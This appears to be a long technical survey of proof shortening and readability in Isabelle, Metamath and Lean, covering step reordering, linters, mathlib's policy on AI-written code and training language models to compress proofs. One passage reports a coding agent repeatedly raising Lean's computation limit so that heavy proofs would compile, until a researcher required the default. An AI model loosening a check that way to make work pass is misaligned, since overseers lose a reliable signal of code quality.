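Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were in the model's prompts when it solved a problem. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When they stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved only one problem fewer than before. That test covered only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence compared with the logs.

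*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same team, examined 189 new successful proofs by one model and found no lemma that the system had copied into more than one of them. The model sometimes adapted a stored lemma, but seldom adapted the same one for different problems. Each attempt also cost about six times as much as one by a simpler method with no library, and with equal budgets LEGO-Prover lost its advantage over that method.

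This objection applies less to set.mm, where theorems build on one another and a program can check every old proof for places to cite a new lemma. Competition problems are deliberately varied, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that their test problems may offer little to reuse. Still, nearly two-thirds of the theorems that Zhou and colleagues extracted also went unused. Anyone who claims that a system has found reusable lemmas needs to count how often proofs use them. Like the modularity score for Lean, that count doesn't show whether a lemma states an idea worth remembering.

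### Inventing definitions

Lemmas shorten a proof's argument, and definitions can be added to shorten its formulas. Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban (2010), in *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions*, look for expressions that recur throughout a proof and replace them with new symbols. They measure a proof's weight by counting every symbol and variable in its formulas. A definition makes the proof lighter overall if its own weight plus the weight of the rewritten proof is less than the original weight.

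For example, take the term f(f(…f(a)…)) with 16 copies of f, which weighs 17. Define

```
d(X) :- f(f(f(f(X))))
```

The definition weighs 8, counting the sign between its two sides. The term becomes d(d(d(d(a)))), which weighs 5, for a total of 13. If the original term had only four copies of f, it would weigh 5, and no definition would lower the total.

For a real proof, their program estimates how much each of many candidate definitions would shorten it, picks the best and applies it wherever it fits. It then repeats the search on the result, which includes the new definition, until it finds no definition that would shorten the proof further. This greedy method can miss a better combination of definitions. The order in which a single definition is applied also matters. For example, d(X) :- f(f(X)) fits f(f(f(f(a)))) in three places, and using the middle one first prevents a second use.

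A definition also makes individual steps harder to check. For example, b follows from "a or b" and "not a". If d stands for "a or b", the step becomes an inference from d and "not a" to b, and a reader has to unfold d to see why it is valid. Vyskočil and colleagues regard each such step as a larger inference that unfolds the definitions, applies the original rule and folds the result again.

They use the reduction in weight as a convenient measure of whether a definition is worthwhile, but acknowledge that it's hard to say what makes a definition mathematically natural. According to Wernhard and Zombori, the 2010 paper observes that mechanically found definitions rarely interest mathematicians and that readers must work to learn new ones. Counting symbols would not distinguish a revealing expression, such as the one Arthan and Oliva wrote as ↓, from an equally frequent one with no interesting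 properties.

### Making the steps visible in Isabelle

Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that calls external provers, usually shows the user very little of what a prover did. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes its default strategy, which is to give several built-in tactics one second each to prove the goal and return the fastest one that succeeds. The resulting one-line proof is short but doesn't explain why the goal holds. Sledgehammer tries to write out the intermediate steps in Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs, only if every tactic fails.

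Writing them out is difficult because the external prover works by contradiction. Suppose A is true, A implies B, and B implies C, and the goal is C. The prover might reason like this:

```
1  not C              the goal, denied
2  not B              from 1 and B → C
3  not A              from 2 and A → B
4  contradiction      from 3 and A
```

Jasmin Blanchette and others developed a translation that turns a proof by contradiction into a direct proof. It replaces each step that depends on the negated goal with its contrapositive and reverses the order of these steps, so "not C, therefore not B" and "not B, therefore not A" become "A, therefore B" and "B, therefore C". If a step derives "not Z" from "not X" and "not Y", and both depend on the negated goal, its contrapositive is "Z, therefore X or Y", and the new proof treats X and Y as separate cases. Steps that don't depend on the negated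 goal stay as they are.

With the three known facts labeled `a`, `ab` and `bc`, the result in Isar looks like this:

```
proof -
  have "B" using a ab by metis
  then show "C" using bc by metis
qed
```

A person can follow the argument from the quoted formulas alone. `metis` only has to justify one small step at a time, which also makes it easier for Isabelle to check a proof that was too hard for a single `metis` call. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), the aim from the start was to give users source text that they could paste into their proofs without having to trust the external prover.

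A step can still be obscure if it cites a very general fact. For example, if a line cites the rule that x + y = y + x for all x and y, the reader has to work out which values of x and y the prover used. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) describes an extension that recovers these values from the prover's output and adds them to the citation. The line gets longer, but the reader no longer has to guess, and Isabelle can sometimes rebuild a proof that would otherwise time out. The extension has been part of Isabelle since the 2025 release.

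### Keeping a premise close to its use

A proof is tiring to read when it keeps referring to something from two pages earlier, even if it has good lemmas and visible steps. Karol Pąk, who worked on Mizar proofs, proposed placing each premise close to the step that uses it. The idea comes from Behaghel's First Law, a principle in linguistics that things that belong together in meaning should be close together in the text. Ideally, the premise is on the line directly above, so Mizar's `then` can replace a label.

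Pąk proved in *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) that finding the order with the most references of this kind is NP-complete. This means that no known method always finds the best order for large proofs in reasonable time, and most experts doubt that one exists. Trying every order is impractical for large proofs, since even ten steps that don't depend on one another have over 3.6 million possible orders. Programs therefore use rules of thumb that usually give a good order. Pąk and Schubert also tested how order affects human readers.

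### Counting what a reader has to remember

*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) measures how many results a reader has to keep in mind at each step. It compares a proof to a lecture at a blackboard, where the lecturer writes down each result and erases it after its last use. The proof is easier to follow if the board never holds many results at once, and if it holds few for most of the lecture.

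To calculate this, they draw the proof as a graph with an arrow from each premise to every step that uses it. They then play a pebbling game on the graph. The player puts pebbles on the steps one at a time, and a step can get a pebble only once all its premises have pebbles. The player removes a pebble as soon as every step that uses that result has had a pebble. The peak cost is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at any time. The cumulative cost is found by counting the pebbles on the graph after each step and adding up the counts.

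Their smallest example has a graph of the following shape (the formulas here are only for illustration):

```
A   Q → S        given
B   Q and R      given
C   Q            from B
D   S            from A and C
```

The table shows which results the reader has to hold after each step.

| Step | Order A, B, C, D | Cost | Order B, C, A, D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | C | 1 |
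| 3 | A, C | 2 | C, A | 2 |
| 4 | D | 1 | D | 1 |
| Cumulative cost | | 6 | | 5 |

Both orders have a peak of 2, but the second has a lower cumulative total because A doesn't have to be kept while C is derived from B.

The general rule is to visit heavier branches first. The program works back from the conclusion through the premises, finishing one branch before it begins the next. In the simplest version, a step's weight is one plus the weights of its premises. C weighs 2 and A weighs 1, so the program visits C's branch first and gets the better order. If it visited the lighter branch first, the reader would have to remember that branch's result throughout the heavier one.

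Another weight, which compiler designers introduced to save registers, estimates the peak that each branch needs. It guarantees the lowest possible peak for tree-shaped proofs, where each result is used at most once. In the small example it gives A and C the same weight, so it can't choose between them. Lindsay and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas, comparing peaks first and breaking ties with a measure of the branch's total size.

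### Results on set.mm

They ran several such rules on 47,248 proofs from set.mm, of which 29,338 are trees. For the proofs that are not trees, the combined rule reduced both the cumulative cost and the peak by a median of 24%. For trees, the median reduction in cumulative cost was 8%, and the median peak didn't change. Many of the trees are short, with little to improve. The median proof in the whole library has 15 steps and a peak of 5.

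Metamath checks a proof with a stack, so the premises of each step must come in the order in which the cited theorem lists them, whether or not that suits a reader. For the proofs that are not trees, choosing the order of the premises at random gave a median improvement of 3%, so Metamath's order was about as good as a random one.

The proof of `prmunb`, the theorem that there are arbitrarily large primes, for example, begins with a fact that it doesn't use until step 48. The combined rule moves that line to step 47. This and the rule's other changes lower the peak from 9 to 6 and the cumulative cost by 39%, from 224 to 137.

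The rule increased the cumulative cost in about 4% of the proofs that are not trees. One cause is that the program has to finish each branch before it starts another, and alternating between them is occasionally better. In those cases the program can keep the original order.

Choosing an order is harder when the measures disagree. In one proof, the new order lowers the cumulative cost from 31 to 27 but raises the peak from 3 to 4. In the proof of `subcan`, the new order lowers the peak from 5 to 4 and the cumulative cost from 24 to 21, but the average distance between a premise and its use rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Fewer premises are also directly above the step that uses them, so the old order would be better by Pąk's principle. Lindsay and colleagues lean toward a low cumulative cost, because a brief spike may be acceptable if there is less to remember overall.

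All these costs are proxies for the load on human memory. A pebble counts the same whether it stands for x = 1 or a formula that fills three lines. The game also assumes that the audience knows when it can forget a result, which is true at a blackboard but not on a page, where readers have to decide for themselves. But readers can look back at an earlier line, so a high cost may matter less in print than in a lecture. Lindsay and colleagues didn't test the new orders on readers, and they doubt that reordering noticeably helps when even the best order has a very high cost.

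In Metamath, reordering the steps of a proof helps readers only if the editor or web page that displays the proof does the reordering. An editor such as `mmj2` can show the steps in any valid order, but set.mm stores them in the order that the stack requires.

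## Shortening Lean proofs by hand and preparing them for a library

Lean users who golf a proof usually start by looking for steps that the library already covers. In this invented example, `a ∣ b` means that a divides b:

```
theorem toy (a b c : ℕ) (h : a ∣ b) : a ∣ b * c := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  rw [hk]
  rw [mul_assoc]
  exact ⟨k * c, rfl⟩
```

The proof writes b as a times k, regroups the product, and gives k times c as the new factor. One easy saving is to merge the two rewrites into `rw [hk, mul_assoc]`, which costs the reader nothing. A much larger one comes from typing `exact?` at the start of the proof. This makes Lean search the library for a theorem that proves the goal, and the whole proof can then shrink to one citation:

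```
theorem toy (a b c : ℕ) (h : a ∣ b) : a ∣ b * c :=
  dvd_mul_of_dvd_left h c
```

The reader no longer sees why the statement is true but learns that it is a standard named fact, which is a good trade for something this simple. Golfers also replace short chains of arithmetic with `omega`, and drop a case split when an automatic tactic can handle all the cases at once.

### Trying a tactic at every step

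David Renshaw's program tryAtEachStep searches for such savings. It runs a chosen tactic at every step of the proofs in a file and lists the places where the tactic closes the goal, according to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index. If `exact?` succeeds at the third of ten steps, the user can often delete everything after it.

Renshaw (2025), in *Searching for Proof Improvements with TryAtEachStep*, reports that running a restricted form of `exact?` over all of mathlib gave 2,811 candidate improvements. A later run of the same command took a night, with 31 jobs in parallel. The tool does not yet time the old and new tactics, though this is on its to-do list, so the user has to check whether a shorter proof is slower. It works only on tactic steps, so it would find nothing to try inside a proof written directly as a term.

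### One proof before and after

Renshaw also combined the tool with LeanCopilot, which uses a small language model to suggest tactics, and ran it on Compfiles, a collection of competition problems. He posted the best early result in *David Renshaw*, a Zulip thread that Bailey (2025) started. That result concerns a lemma from a 1998 Polish problem about a sequence a. The lemma assumes that 7 divides at least one term, and that every term divisible by 7 is followed at some point by another (assumption `h` below). It concludes that, for every N, some term beyond position N is divisible by 7.

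The proof is by induction on N. Here is the case N = 0, slightly abridged and with new variable names. In it, `hk` is the fact that 7 divides term k.

```
-- before
· obtain later | not_later := lt_or_ge 0 k
  · exact ⟨k, later, hk⟩
  · have eq : k = 0 := eq_bot_iff.mpr not_later
    rw [eq] at hk
    exact h 0 hk

-- after
· obtain ⟨M, gt, div⟩ := h k hk
  exact ⟨M, pos_of_gt gt, div⟩
```

The old version splits into two cases. If k comes after 0, it uses k. Otherwise k must be 0, and it uses `h` to get a later term. The new version applies `h` immediately and needs no case split, because `h` gives a term M after k, and M comes after 0 whatever k is.

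The inductive step changes in the same way. It starts from a position m with n < m (the fact `hnm`) where 7 divides the term (`hm`), and it needs a position beyond n + 1.

```
-- before
  obtain later | not_later := lt_or_ge (n + 1) m
  · exact ⟨m, later, hm⟩
  · have eq : m = n + 1 := le_antisymm not_later hnm
    rw [eq] at hm
    exact h (n + 1) hm

-- after
  obtain ⟨M, gt, div⟩ := h m hm
  exact ⟨M, by omega, div⟩
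```

Four lines replaced the original ten, which cut the token count from 112 to 43 by Gu and colleagues' way of counting. The new lines name one library theorem instead of three. Most of the gain came from a better idea (always take the next term), which also makes the proof easier to explain.

The drawbacks are small. In the second change, `omega` hides the two steps of a calculation, that m is at least n + 1 and that M is greater than m. The published version also gives its two new facts the uninformative names `left` and `right`.

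Renshaw noted that the automatic tactic `aesop` did not find these improvements on its own. He guessed that the language model was needed to choose the arguments for `h`.

### When to leave the argument visible

In the new proof, automation handles an inequality that any reader could check, and the line that applies `h` still shows the idea. If a tactic had closed the entire induction in one word, the golfed proof would be even shorter but less readable, because a reader would have to rediscover the idea.

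The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* for Mathlib, which are mostly about layout, set a general rule of one tactic per line. A short sequence of tactics may share a line if it corresponds to a single mathematical idea, though separate lines are still preferable. The guidelines discourage blank lines inside a proof and encourage comments, on the grounds that even a short comment is more informative than a gap. Shortening a proof by joining tactics with semicolons or deleting comments therefore goes against the house style.

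Replacing a powerful tactic with a simpler one can also make a proof run faster. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe how mathlib's maintainers keep a library of 1.9 million lines in working order. They found that a simpler tactic such as `fun_prop` could almost always replace `measurability`, which relies on a general proof search, and that this noticeably reduced running time.

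### Linters that protect against future changes

A proof in mathlib has to keep working as the rest of the library constantly changes. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn and Ebner, 2020) describes how maintainers were already using linters to help with this. Baanen and colleagues (2025) counted 26 linters in mathlib that inspect commands as the author writes them, and 10 more in the packages it depends on. Some flag tactics that do nothing, and others flag proofs that work today but are likely to break.

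The `flexible` linter belongs to the second kind. It divides tactics into flexible ones, such as `simp`, which do something useful to many different goals, and rigid ones, such as `rw`, which make one specific change. It warns when a rigid tactic acts on a goal or hypothesis that a flexible tactic has just modified. Suppose a goal contains f(n + 0), and `hf` is an equation whose left side is f(n):

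```
simp
rw [hf]
```

Here `simp` turns f(n + 0) into f(n), and `rw` then uses the equation. Months later, somebody adds a library fact that lets `simp` rewrite f(n) as g(n). Now `simp` goes one step further than before, `rw` finds no f(n), and the proof fails although nobody touched it. The usual repair is to name the facts that `simp` may use:

```
simp only [Nat.add_zero]
rw [hf]
```

The first line now has five tokens instead of one, but a new library fact can't change what it does. The style guidelines give an example of this pattern, with `simp only` just before `rw`. Some flexible tactics, such as `ring`, put expressions in a standard form. Their output is more predictable, so the linter allows a rigid tactic after them.

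At the end of a proof, where `simp` closes the goal, the Lean community instead asks authors to leave the call alone unless it is especially slow or the proof breaks otherwise. The form the goal passes through on the way doesn't matter, and extra facts seldom do any harm. Replacing `simp` with `simp only` can add several lines of basic facts, among which a reader may overlook the few that matter. The proof will also break when someone renames any fact on the list. Baanen and colleagues add that speed is now a much weaker reason to make the replacement, since Lean 4 is much better than Lean 3 at finding the relevant facts.

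A search for the fewest tokens would use bare `simp` both at the end of a proof, where it is appropriate, and in the middle, where it is risky. Running the `flexible` linter on the result is an easy way to catch the risky cases.

Three other linters enforce habits that cost a few tokens or some effort:

- `multiGoal` warns when a tactic leaves several goals and the author does not mark off the proof of each with a dot. With the dots, a later failure affects one identifiable branch, and a reader can see where each part begins.
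- `setOption` flags an increase in Lean's limit on heartbeats that applies to a whole file. An author may raise the limit for a single theorem, but a whole file that needs more is probably hiding a deeper problem.
- `haveLet` flags the use of `have` to introduce an object instead of a fact. After `have`, Lean forgets how the author built the object, which can make later steps fail in confusing ways.

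### What reviewers look for

Every contribution to mathlib also needs a maintainer's approval. The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists what to consider when reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base), roughly from easiest to hardest: style, documentation, location, improvements, and integration with the library. Golfing helps with the easier items, but judging whether a theorem has the right generality, or duplicates something under another name, requires knowledge of the whole library. *MathlibPR* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict which pull requests the maintainers merged, when all of them already pass the build checks.

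Mathlib's reviewers have limited time. Baanen and colleagues counted about 30 maintainers, many of them volunteers, and about 1,500 open pull requests, so someone with thousands of automatically shortened proofs can't simply submit them all. Under the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, corrections of documented style violations are welcome, but maintainers may close other purely stylistic changes that the affected files' authors have not approved.

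### Sphere packing in dimension 8

The largest documented clean-up of machine-written Lean began in early 2026. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the E₈ packing is the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and in 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report that the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss, an AI system built by Math, Inc., finished the main theorem in five days. That brought the code to 80,000 lines, which compression and refactoring then reduced to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues say that generating the proof was easier than this clean-up, but they don't say how long the clean-up took.

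Other accounts give different sizes. Math, Inc. (2026) reports that automatic refactoring with Gauss cut its sphere-packing code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000 in the released version. That release presumably includes the proof for dimension 24, which alone has over 200,000 lines according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The number theorist David Loeffler, whose work the project uses, gives 200,000 lines for dimension 8, since cut to 50,000. His slides, *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026), describe the quality of the code as "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". For dimension 8, the project's paper is the safer source for the size before the clean-up, and the 50,000 figure may reflect later work.

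Before announcing the result, the project's maintainers checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms and no obvious tricks with Lean's internals. Renshaw ran `lean4checker` on it. These checks established that the theorem was proved, but the maintainers still did not merge the code. In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers invite volunteers to weekly online sessions to golf, refactor, generalize and modularize it. They had already accepted smaller outside contributions. Cameron Freer, who had written Lean instructions for the language model Claude, submitted 36 pull requests in a few weeks, and the maintainers had merged 16 by the time of their post.

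Hariharan and colleagues report that Gauss, whose code they are cleaning up, introduced many small definitions that a person would have written directly into a proof, and repeated patterns instead of turning them into lemmas. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in mathlib. A minimizer like Metamath's could probably find some of the duplicated theorems, but deciding how to divide a proof of several hundred lines takes more judgment. There was also so much code that the team was still investigating how closely it followed the intended argument.

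### An expert review of a smaller project

Ilin and Nugent (2026) give a more detailed record of the same kind of work in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They wrote the Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, and gave the coding agent Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. The agent produced about 5,000 lines with no gaps in nine active days. One of the two, an expert on mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked through the resulting checklist in about two weeks, ending with two days of compression and a final pass for names and documentation. Review and repair took more than twice as long as the proof. At list prices, the Claude usage for the whole project would have cost about $13,000, but Ilin and Nugent paid for a $200 subscription.

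The reviewer was harshest about the agent's definitions and considered only one of the 62 good enough for a library. One of the others named the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which is just as easy to write out. Such a name also gets in the way of `simp`, which works from the form of the goal and may not recognize the inequality behind the name. Another defined a construction only for the kind of object that the theorem needed, although the construction makes sense far more generally. A later user who needs the general version might find it easier to start again.

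Many of the theorems were also too narrow. Several assumed a special kind of exact sequence when the proof worked for any exact sequence. The agents made every correction of this kind that the reviewer listed, but when asked to look for similar cases themselves, they found almost none of value. According to the second review, the file organization was fixed and the proofs were better but uneven, while the definitions were no better than before.

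Reviewers should care about the heartbeat limit, which restricts computing time, because enforcing it can lead to better-structured code. During the proving phase, when proofs took too much computation to check, the agent kept raising the limit from the default of 200,000, at one point to 12.8 million. One of the researchers told it to make everything compile with the default. That reopened 21 gaps, which the agent closed again partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas.

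This is a single theorem, and the only reviewer was also one of the paper's authors. Still, it is clear what the agents could and couldn't repair, and the difference matters for any automatic shortening. Shortening each proof separately leaves every definition and theorem statement in the project unchanged, including the 61 bad definitions. To remove those, someone has to redesign the steps between the main theorem and mathlib. Ilin and Nugent's compression found real redundancy, but they regard short code as only a proxy for quality.

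The same problem arises in Agda, another proof assistant. *Autoformalizing the calculation of $\pi_3(S^2)$* (2026) describes a proof that Codex wrote in Agda. The team reports that the raw code isn't yet good enough to submit to the Agda library it builds on, and doesn't consider such a project finished until it has contributed to that library.

### How machine-written libraries differ from mathlib

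Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, measured four libraries written by AI with little human review and compared them with mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. The table gives the range for each group.

| Measure | Reviewed by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate facts (`have` or `suffices`) per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Median proof length in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 |
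| Declarations that other files can't use | 1–4% | 14–37% |
| Declarations that are instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% |

An instance records in Lean that an object has some general structure, for example that the integers form a ring, so that every theorem about rings applies to them automatically. With fewer instances and more private declarations, the results are harder to build on.

The first row is a reason for caution about treating `have` as a sign of good structure. Ahuja and colleagues' modularity score is higher for proofs with extra facts stated inside them, but mathlib proofs rarely contain any. Asher and Pellegrino argue that many such facts should be separate lemmas, because other proofs can't use a fact stated inside a proof. A tool that adds `have` steps may make a long proof easier to follow while moving it further from mathlib's style.

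Part of the difference probably comes from the purpose of the code. Mathlib's community keeps some one-off proofs outside the main library, and these average 0.89 intermediate facts per theorem, about the same as two of the AI-written libraries. But only 3.3% of the declarations in these one-off proofs are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in private declarations. The study can't show how much of the gap AI authorship causes, because it covers few libraries and mathlib has had years of refactoring that the others have not.

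### Policies on AI-written contributions

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but under the policy in force in June 2026, contributors must state in the pull request which tools they used and how. They must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code. In March 2026, the Lean community judged AI-written code to be far below mathlib's standards for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library. Bringing code up to that level requires someone who can write Lean by hand. The policy describes a submission without such a person as counterproductive, because it takes the maintainers more effort than it is worth.

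Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, needs many facts about elliptic curves that mathlib doesn't have. In the Zulip thread *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most maintainers seemed horrified by the idea of AI writing mathlib, and asked what exactly the problem was. He expected that current tools could develop the theory of elliptic curves he needs, but in very poor Lean, with proofs ten times as long.

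One response is to keep this code elsewhere. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a library called "merely true", which would accept any AI-written proof that compiles, with no human review. Anyone could golf or refactor its contents. After each Lean update, the maintainers would delete the files that no longer worked, and AI agents could restore them. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an existing archive of about 3.2 million lines that uses linters and a language model as reviewers, while AI agents shorten the code and reduce its compile time. The paper is weak evidence of the archive's quality because it is the project's description of itself and, by its own account, almost entirely AI-written.

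A library without human reviewers needs some other way to decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, suggests accepting only changes that lower this cost:

```
log(tokens) + log(linter warnings)
  + log(sum of squared proof lengths) + log(compile work)
```

Squaring the lengths penalizes a few very long proofs more than many short ones, but the formula heavily favors brevity. If a rewrite halved every length, the first term would allow the compile work to double and the third would allow it to quadruple, so the library could take almost eight times as long to compile and the change would still count as an improvement. The blogger expects that the best library by such a formula would look odd in unforeseen ways, and that people would have to keep adjusting it to match their tastes.

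## Training a language model to shorten Lean proofs

Shortening thousands of machine-written proofs by hand would take too long, so two research teams have trained language models to do it. Gu and colleagues trained ProofOptimizer on proofs generated by another model and tested it on long competition proofs. Ahuja and colleagues trained ImProver 2 on proofs people wrote for research projects. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

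A model normally learns a rewriting task from pairs of texts, one before the change and one after. Very few such pairs exist for Lean proofs, so both teams had the model write its own examples and used Lean to reject the ones that didn't work.

### Making 145,000 practice proofs

Gu and colleagues first needed proofs that were worth shortening. They estimate that only about 5% of the problems in Goedel-Pset, a large collection of Lean problems, ask for a proof and not just a calculation. So they made new theorems out of the written solutions to existing problems:

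1. They collected problems that came with a solution in ordinary language, and left out the simple calculations.
2. They trained a model to turn each solution into a Lean sketch, usually with 2 to 10 intermediate facts. Each fact had the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof.
3. They made every fact into a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 theorems. A script tried a series of automatic tactics on each one, and they discarded the theorems that it could prove. This left 307,000.
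4. The prover Goedel-Prover-V2 made four attempts at each remaining theorem and proved 145,000 of them.

For example, suppose a sequence starts with a(1) = 1 and each term is 2 more than the one before. A sketch might contain the statements a(n + 1) = a(n) + 2 and a(n) = 2n − 1. The script would discard the first because it only repeats an assumption, and turn the second into a practice theorem.

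The practice proofs have a median length of 204 tokens, and the longest has 10,958. No person wrote or shortened any of them, but the method still depends on existing problems and their written solutions.

### Expert iteration

The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and trained it further on about a billion tokens of Lean and related mathematics. They then used expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own best results. Each round went as follows:

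1. The model wrote four rewrites of every practice proof.
2. Lean checked them, and a program kept the shortest valid proof, with the original as one of the candidates.
3. If that proof was at least 20% shorter than the one the model had started from, the two became a training pair.
4. The model trained on the pairs, and the next round started from the shortened proofs.

The 20% rule was meant to stop the model from learning trivial edits. There were three rounds, and the later ones also paired the new proof with the original. For example, if the first round cuts a proof from 200 tokens to 150 and the second cuts it to 110, the second round adds both 150 → 110 and 200 → 110 as training pairs, so the model trains on a bigger cut than it managed in one attempt.

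### Reinforcement learning

Expert iteration ignores everything except the best attempt. For a second version of the model, the team stopped after two rounds and switched to reinforcement learning, which scores every attempt. The reward for rewriting a proof x as y is the share of its length that the rewrite removes:

```
R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|    if Lean accepts y and |y| ≤ |x|
R(x, y) = 0                    otherwise
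```

Here |x| is the number of tokens in x. In their preprint, Gu and colleagues give the fraction with its sign reversed, which would penalize shorter proofs. The sign is correct in the published version.

The model makes eight attempts at each proof, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the original has 100 tokens, two attempts are valid proofs with 60 and 80 tokens, and Lean rejects the other six. The rewards are 0.4, 0.2 and six zeros, which average 0.075. Training makes the 60-token proof much more likely, the 80-token proof a little more likely, and the failures less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, the training skips those attempts because none did better or worse than average.

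### What more attempts are worth

Anyone using such a model can make many attempts and keep the best. Gu and colleagues therefore report two figures for each number of attempts k. The first, min@k, is the length of the shortest valid proof among the k attempts and the original. The second, red@k, is the reduction that this represents:

```
red@k = 1 − min@k / |p|
```

where p is the original proof. To reduce the effect of luck, they sample more than k attempts and average over every possible choice of k from them. Take the 1,000-token proof from the start of this report, for which three attempts scored 700, 1,000 and 1,000. Averaging over single attempts gives a min@1 of 900 and a red@1 of 10%. Two of the three possible pairs contain the 700-token proof, so min@2 is 800 and red@2 is 20%. With all three, min@3 is 700 and red@3 is 30%.

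The table shows the mean reductions for proofs that the linter had already trimmed. The team smoothed the reinforcement learning figures because they vary during training.

| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewrites | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
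| Expert iteration, three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not trained for the task | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |

A single attempt at shortening a proof was much better after reinforcement learning than after two rounds of expert iteration. With 32 attempts, though, reinforcement learning gained almost nothing on miniF2F and did worse on PutnamBench. The attempts had become too similar, so making more of them helped less.

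Suppose, for example, that a model has two ways to rewrite a proof. A cautious rewrite removes 30% of the tokens and works nine times in ten, while a bold one removes 80% but works only once in twenty. On average, a cautious attempt saves 27% and a bold attempt saves 4%, so rewarding the average saving trains the model to be cautious. With 32 attempts, the cautious model is almost certain to save 30%, but no more. A model that always tried the bold rewrite would have an 81% chance of at least one success, and its best attempt would save nearly 65% on average.

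The last version of ProofOptimizer in the table starts from the model produced by the second round of expert iteration and adds reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the model was given no short proofs to copy and Lean checked every rewrite. But the score measures how well the method works on a fixed set of proofs after extra training on that set, not how well the trained model would handle new ones.

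### Shortening a proof in rounds

The best results came from shortening each proof repeatedly. In each round, the model makes many attempts to shorten the proof, and the program keeps the shortest valid version as the starting point for the next round. Gu and colleagues used the model from expert iteration for this because its attempts vary more. It made 64 attempts per proof in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two.

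| Average tokens | Original | After linting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 334 | 302 | 144 | 126 | 104 | 75 |
| PutnamBench | 1,468 | 1,359 | 1,123 | 1,061 | 969 | 811 |

By the end, the mean reduction per proof was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. The last two rounds used 84% of all the attempts, but they were still worth running for PutnamBench, where they shortened proofs by another 158 tokens on average. The model's output was also more random in those rounds, so the extra attempts may not account for all of the further shortening.

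Working in rounds is much more efficient than making all the attempts at once. In one test, a single round of 1,024 attempts reduced the average proof length to 110 tokens on miniF2F and 987 on PutnamBench. Six rounds of 64 attempts, 384 in total, produced shorter proofs on average, even though the single large round seems to have started from proofs already shortened in round 1. Its results for one attempt match the proof lengths after round 1. Within the single large round, each doubling of the attempts from 32 upwards saved only 4 more tokens on miniF2F and 17 to 20 on PutnamBench.

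Working in rounds probably helps because a rewrite with several changes fails if any one of them is wrong. In rounds, the model can make one change, check it with Lean, and start the next change from the checked proof. This matters more for long proofs, which have more to remove but are easier to break. Lean accepted 63% of the model's first-round rewrites on miniF2F, but only 27% on PutnamBench.

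### Why repairing failed rewrites did not pay

Because so many rewrites fail, the team gave each failed one, along with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2, which had one attempt to repair it. The prover fixed 62% of the failures on miniF2F and 17% on PutnamBench. The table compares the resulting average proof lengths with those from generating more rewrites instead.

| Method | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
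|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | 144 | 1,123 |
| 64 attempts, plus repair and linting | 132 | 1,107 |
| 128 attempts | 130 | 1,099 |
| 64 attempts, then 64 more on the best result | 125 | 1,095 |

Repair helped, but less than trying again. It also took far more computing time, because the repair model has 32 billion parameters and writes long reasoning before it answers.

The linting figures showed that very few of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best rewrite the team already had. The model making the repairs, Goedel-Prover-V2, had learned to make proofs pass and had also written the overlong originals.

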